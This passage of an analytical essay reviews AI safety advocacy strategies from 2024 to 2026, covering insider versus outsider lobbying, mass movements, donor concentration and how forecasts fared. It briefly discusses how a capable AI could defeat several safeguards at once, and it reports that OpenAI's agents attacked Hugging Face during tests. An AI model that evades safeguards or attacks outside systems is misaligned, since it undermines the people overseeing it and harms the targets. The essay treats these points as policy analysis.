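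The signatures ControlAI has collected from British politicians show that advocates can talk about extinction without losing access in Westminster, at least to politicians who don't run a ministry. No government has yet adopted what the group asks for. The Center for AI Policy was equally frank in Washington, where Green-Lowe complained that it had too few staff for all the meetings it wanted. Both groups' experience suggests that frankness reduces access less than cautious advocates feared, but it is little evidence of whether frankness produces laws.

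According to Transformer, MIRI's leaders turned sharply towards public outreach after decades of treating it as a distraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in Time magazine in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so Trump's later return to office can't explain why the change began.

### The case for private advice

In mid-2026 Charbel argued that advocates still undervalued private work with ministers' advisers. He came from technical research and at first found such work slightly distasteful, which gives his change of mind some weight. He also runs an organisation that does mostly private work, and he asked funders to stop favouring projects whose results are easy to see.

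Charbel's argument depends on how many people decide policy. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a campaigner can annoy a few without doing much harm. In an executive, perhaps three or four people decide AI policy, and they all know one another. Charbel used to arrive with prepared talking points, a style he calls the "bazooka". Now he finds out what an adviser is working on, sends short notes that help with it, and may wait months for a question close to his own concerns to come up. He recommends this for France, where the president is unusually powerful and much AI law comes from Brussels, but he thinks ControlAI's approach makes sense in Britain, where ministers come from Parliament.

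He traces part of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders to a technical question, whether many imperfect safeguards add up to good protection. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one danger in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same danger only once in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if a capable AI system could defeat all three safeguards with the same skill, the chance of all three failing would stay close to one in ten. People who expect safeguards to fail independently see value in each new rule on audits or incident reports, while those who expect a common failure think such rules leave the main danger in place. Charbel accepts that technical safeguards may fail together, but replies that legal and political ones tend to fail for other reasons, and that a safeguard that catches a model misbehaving can create support for stronger measures.

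Tom, the commenter who had questioned how much credit CeSIA deserved, objected that private work gets no outside correction, so someone who writes a bad memo may never learn that it was bad. He also said that advisers who need to stay welcome have a reason to avoid raising anything disturbing, and may end up slowing policy down. He did not want advisers to do less private work, but he wanted them to give officials their honest reasoning, so that trust would depend on the quality of the argument rather than on offering political cover.

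Charbel agrees that an adviser must eventually explain the risks or become a sycophant. But the adviser still judges his own work. CeSIA could answer more of the objection by letting another group review its memos confidentially, or by publishing them after the relevant decisions have been made.

He claimed in an early draft of his post that the general public has no power. He withdrew the claim because child safety dominates AI policy in several countries, mostly due to public concern.

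### The dispute over a mass movement

Advocates who want a popular movement and those who fear one also disagree about how much power the public has. Transformer's spring 2026 article presents both camps, though the magazine favours a broader base. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety advocates can never match the industry's money by persuasion alone and need allies who bring votes, such as workers, parents and people near data centres. John Sherman, who now runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, still cares most about extinction but wants to start from whatever worries a family already has.

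Some insiders agree with part of this diagnosis. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people making videos about AI safety, says the field leaves out many of the people AI is already affecting.

Leicht fears that a broad movement would become an "omnicause" that promotes everyone's complaints and drops the risk of catastrophe. He argues that causes that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and that a badly run campaign could waste the movement's expert credibility. In a 2025 essay quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, he made a related point about jobs, arguing that the political anger was too strong to fade but had no workable policy to gather around.

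In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This result can be used to support both McCoy's view that an unpopular concern needs popular allies and Leicht's view that negotiators will trade away an alliance's least popular concern first.

The defeat of the federal override in 2025 supports McCoy, since governors, musicians and parents' groups won something that AI safety advocates also wanted. Opposition to data centres is better evidence for Leicht, because it grew quickly in 2026 without a matching rise in worry about AI itself in the Annenberg surveys. No movement is yet large enough to test Leicht's main fear. Marches organised by safety groups have drawn a couple of hundred people at most.

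### What became of the plan of 2024

In April 2026 a series of posts discussed whether the AI safety community had already lost. The first, *Have we already lost?* (2026), set out the plan its author had believed in two years earlier. Advocates would gain time by getting companies to promise to pause if tests showed danger. Meanwhile, researchers would build AI systems that could help with safety research, then use them to solve problems they couldn't solve alone. The last step received the least work, and many people hoped to improvise it. A reader objected that this was the plan of one influential circle around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that other groups had been trying other approaches.

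The author had helped write the original proposal for company safety frameworks, which makes the author's judgment of them more credible than a rival's would be. The second post, also titled *Have we already lost?*, concluded that individual companies were unlikely to keep their promises. Most companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had then weakened its own. The post also claimed that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the community no longer really existed outside the company.

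Commenters called the last claim exaggerated, especially for policy work, and the post offered no count to support it. Even a weaker version would matter, because if Anthropic employs a large share of the people best able to judge it, fewer are left to criticise it from outside.

The third post, *Have we already lost?* (2026), nevertheless answered no. It noted that most government institutes and company safety teams had survived and that American voters remained sceptical of AI. It also cited as reassuring that models were bad at covert action and did not coherently pursue particular goals. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes that reassurance much weaker, although it does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

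The author also hoped that American hostility would make European governments more willing to act independently. Britain's experience that autumn was discouraging, because the Trump administration was able to stop the British institute from testing frontier models. One commenter said Europe had stronger leverage in the Dutch equipment that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on.

### Leicht's warning about new money

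Donors, like talent, may soon be concentrated in a few companies. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers went public, and to spend some of the money on AI policy. He worried that too few groups were ready to receive it, and that the leading ones were all relying on the same strategy.

Leicht's example was the campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation against Representative Lori Trahan. Its advertisements tied federal preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention the safety rules in her draft. Leicht thought the organisation was betting that waiting would bring better terms, alongside labour and child-safety groups that would never accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety rules. He considered this bet reasonable for one organisation but dangerous for a whole movement, and wanted a wider range of groups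 and super PACs, including some that Republicans would trust. He acknowledged that he was biased because he liked the draft.

The case for concentrating money is that dividing it may leave too little to protect anyone, and that a Democrat can't win without labour and child-safety groups anyway. Leicht replied that money helps most in getting a politician to adopt a position, and that spending beyond that mostly attracts opposing money, as it did in Alex Bores's primary.

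The strategy of waiting has worked well so far, since Trahan's proposed override has shrunk twice. But the Democrats' victory probably did more than any advertisement to cause the second reduction, and Congress has still passed nothing. Leicht's claim that campaign money was scaring candidates away from AI has held up less well, since many Democrats attacked the industry and won.

His proposal also does not address donors' conflicts of interest, since employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial stake in how governments regulate it, whichever group they give to. Supporting several organisations with different demands might limit any one donor's influence, but only if some of those organisations are willing to ask for rules that would cost their donors money.

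### What organisations and funders changed

Since 2024, advocates have put more effort into public and legislative work while continuing to give private advice. MIRI promoted a bestselling book, and Singh's accelerator started an eight-week fellowship for video creators. ControlAI took its briefings to congressional offices in Washington, where the Center for AI Policy had done similar work before it closed. Individual donors began sharing lists of lobbying groups to support, and at least one did so after reading Williams's account of the closure.

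Training has changed less. Supporters of more advocacy counted over ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. A reader replied that an advocacy fellowship had just finished its first round, though its definition of advocacy seemed broad enough to include journalism.

The essays probably caused few of these changes. Public First, which moved safety money into elections, was formed to oppose the industry's network, which started first. Advocates also ignored some advice. Leicht had told them to avoid state bills, but safety groups kept sponsoring SB 53 and then defended state laws against Congress.

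### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast | Made by | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats have a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate | Lintz, January 2025 | They won both |
| Warning incidents become somewhat less likely as companies keep strong models internal | Lintz, January 2025 | Agents in OpenAI's own tests caused the best-known incident |
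| A startling capability or failure could revive political interest | Whittlestone, 2025 | Mythos and the breaches did so |
| Democrats are unlikely to make AI safety a priority in 2026 | Leicht, early 2025 | Many campaigned against technology companies; no agreed plan for frontier AI |
| A bill with massive support in May 2025 could produce working rules by October 2027 | Green-Lowe, 2025 | Untested, because no bill had that support |
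| New employee money will provoke a backlash if only a few groups receive it | Leicht, July 2026 | Untested |

Lintz's odds implied at most a 20% chance that Democrats would win both chambers. The election result does not discredit those odds, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But it does make his warning about alienating Democrats look more valuable than his advice to concentrate on the right. Lintz also argued that rules should cover internal use because dangerous models might never leave the company. He was right about that possibility, but he wrongly assumed that an internal model's failures would stay hidden.

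Whittlestone's forecast was easier to get right because she named a possibility without giving odds or a date. Her advice to have policies ready before interest returned has held up well. Embedded evaluation and ControlAI's bill both existed before the summer's breaches, but only embedded evaluation won commitments from companies.

When reports of layoffs at the US institute spread in February 2025, Green-Lowe told Fortune (2025) that the cuts, if confirmed, would severely damage the government's ability to study AI risks. The institute survived, but outsiders can't tell how much expertise it lost because there is no published count of its staff before and after the change of government.
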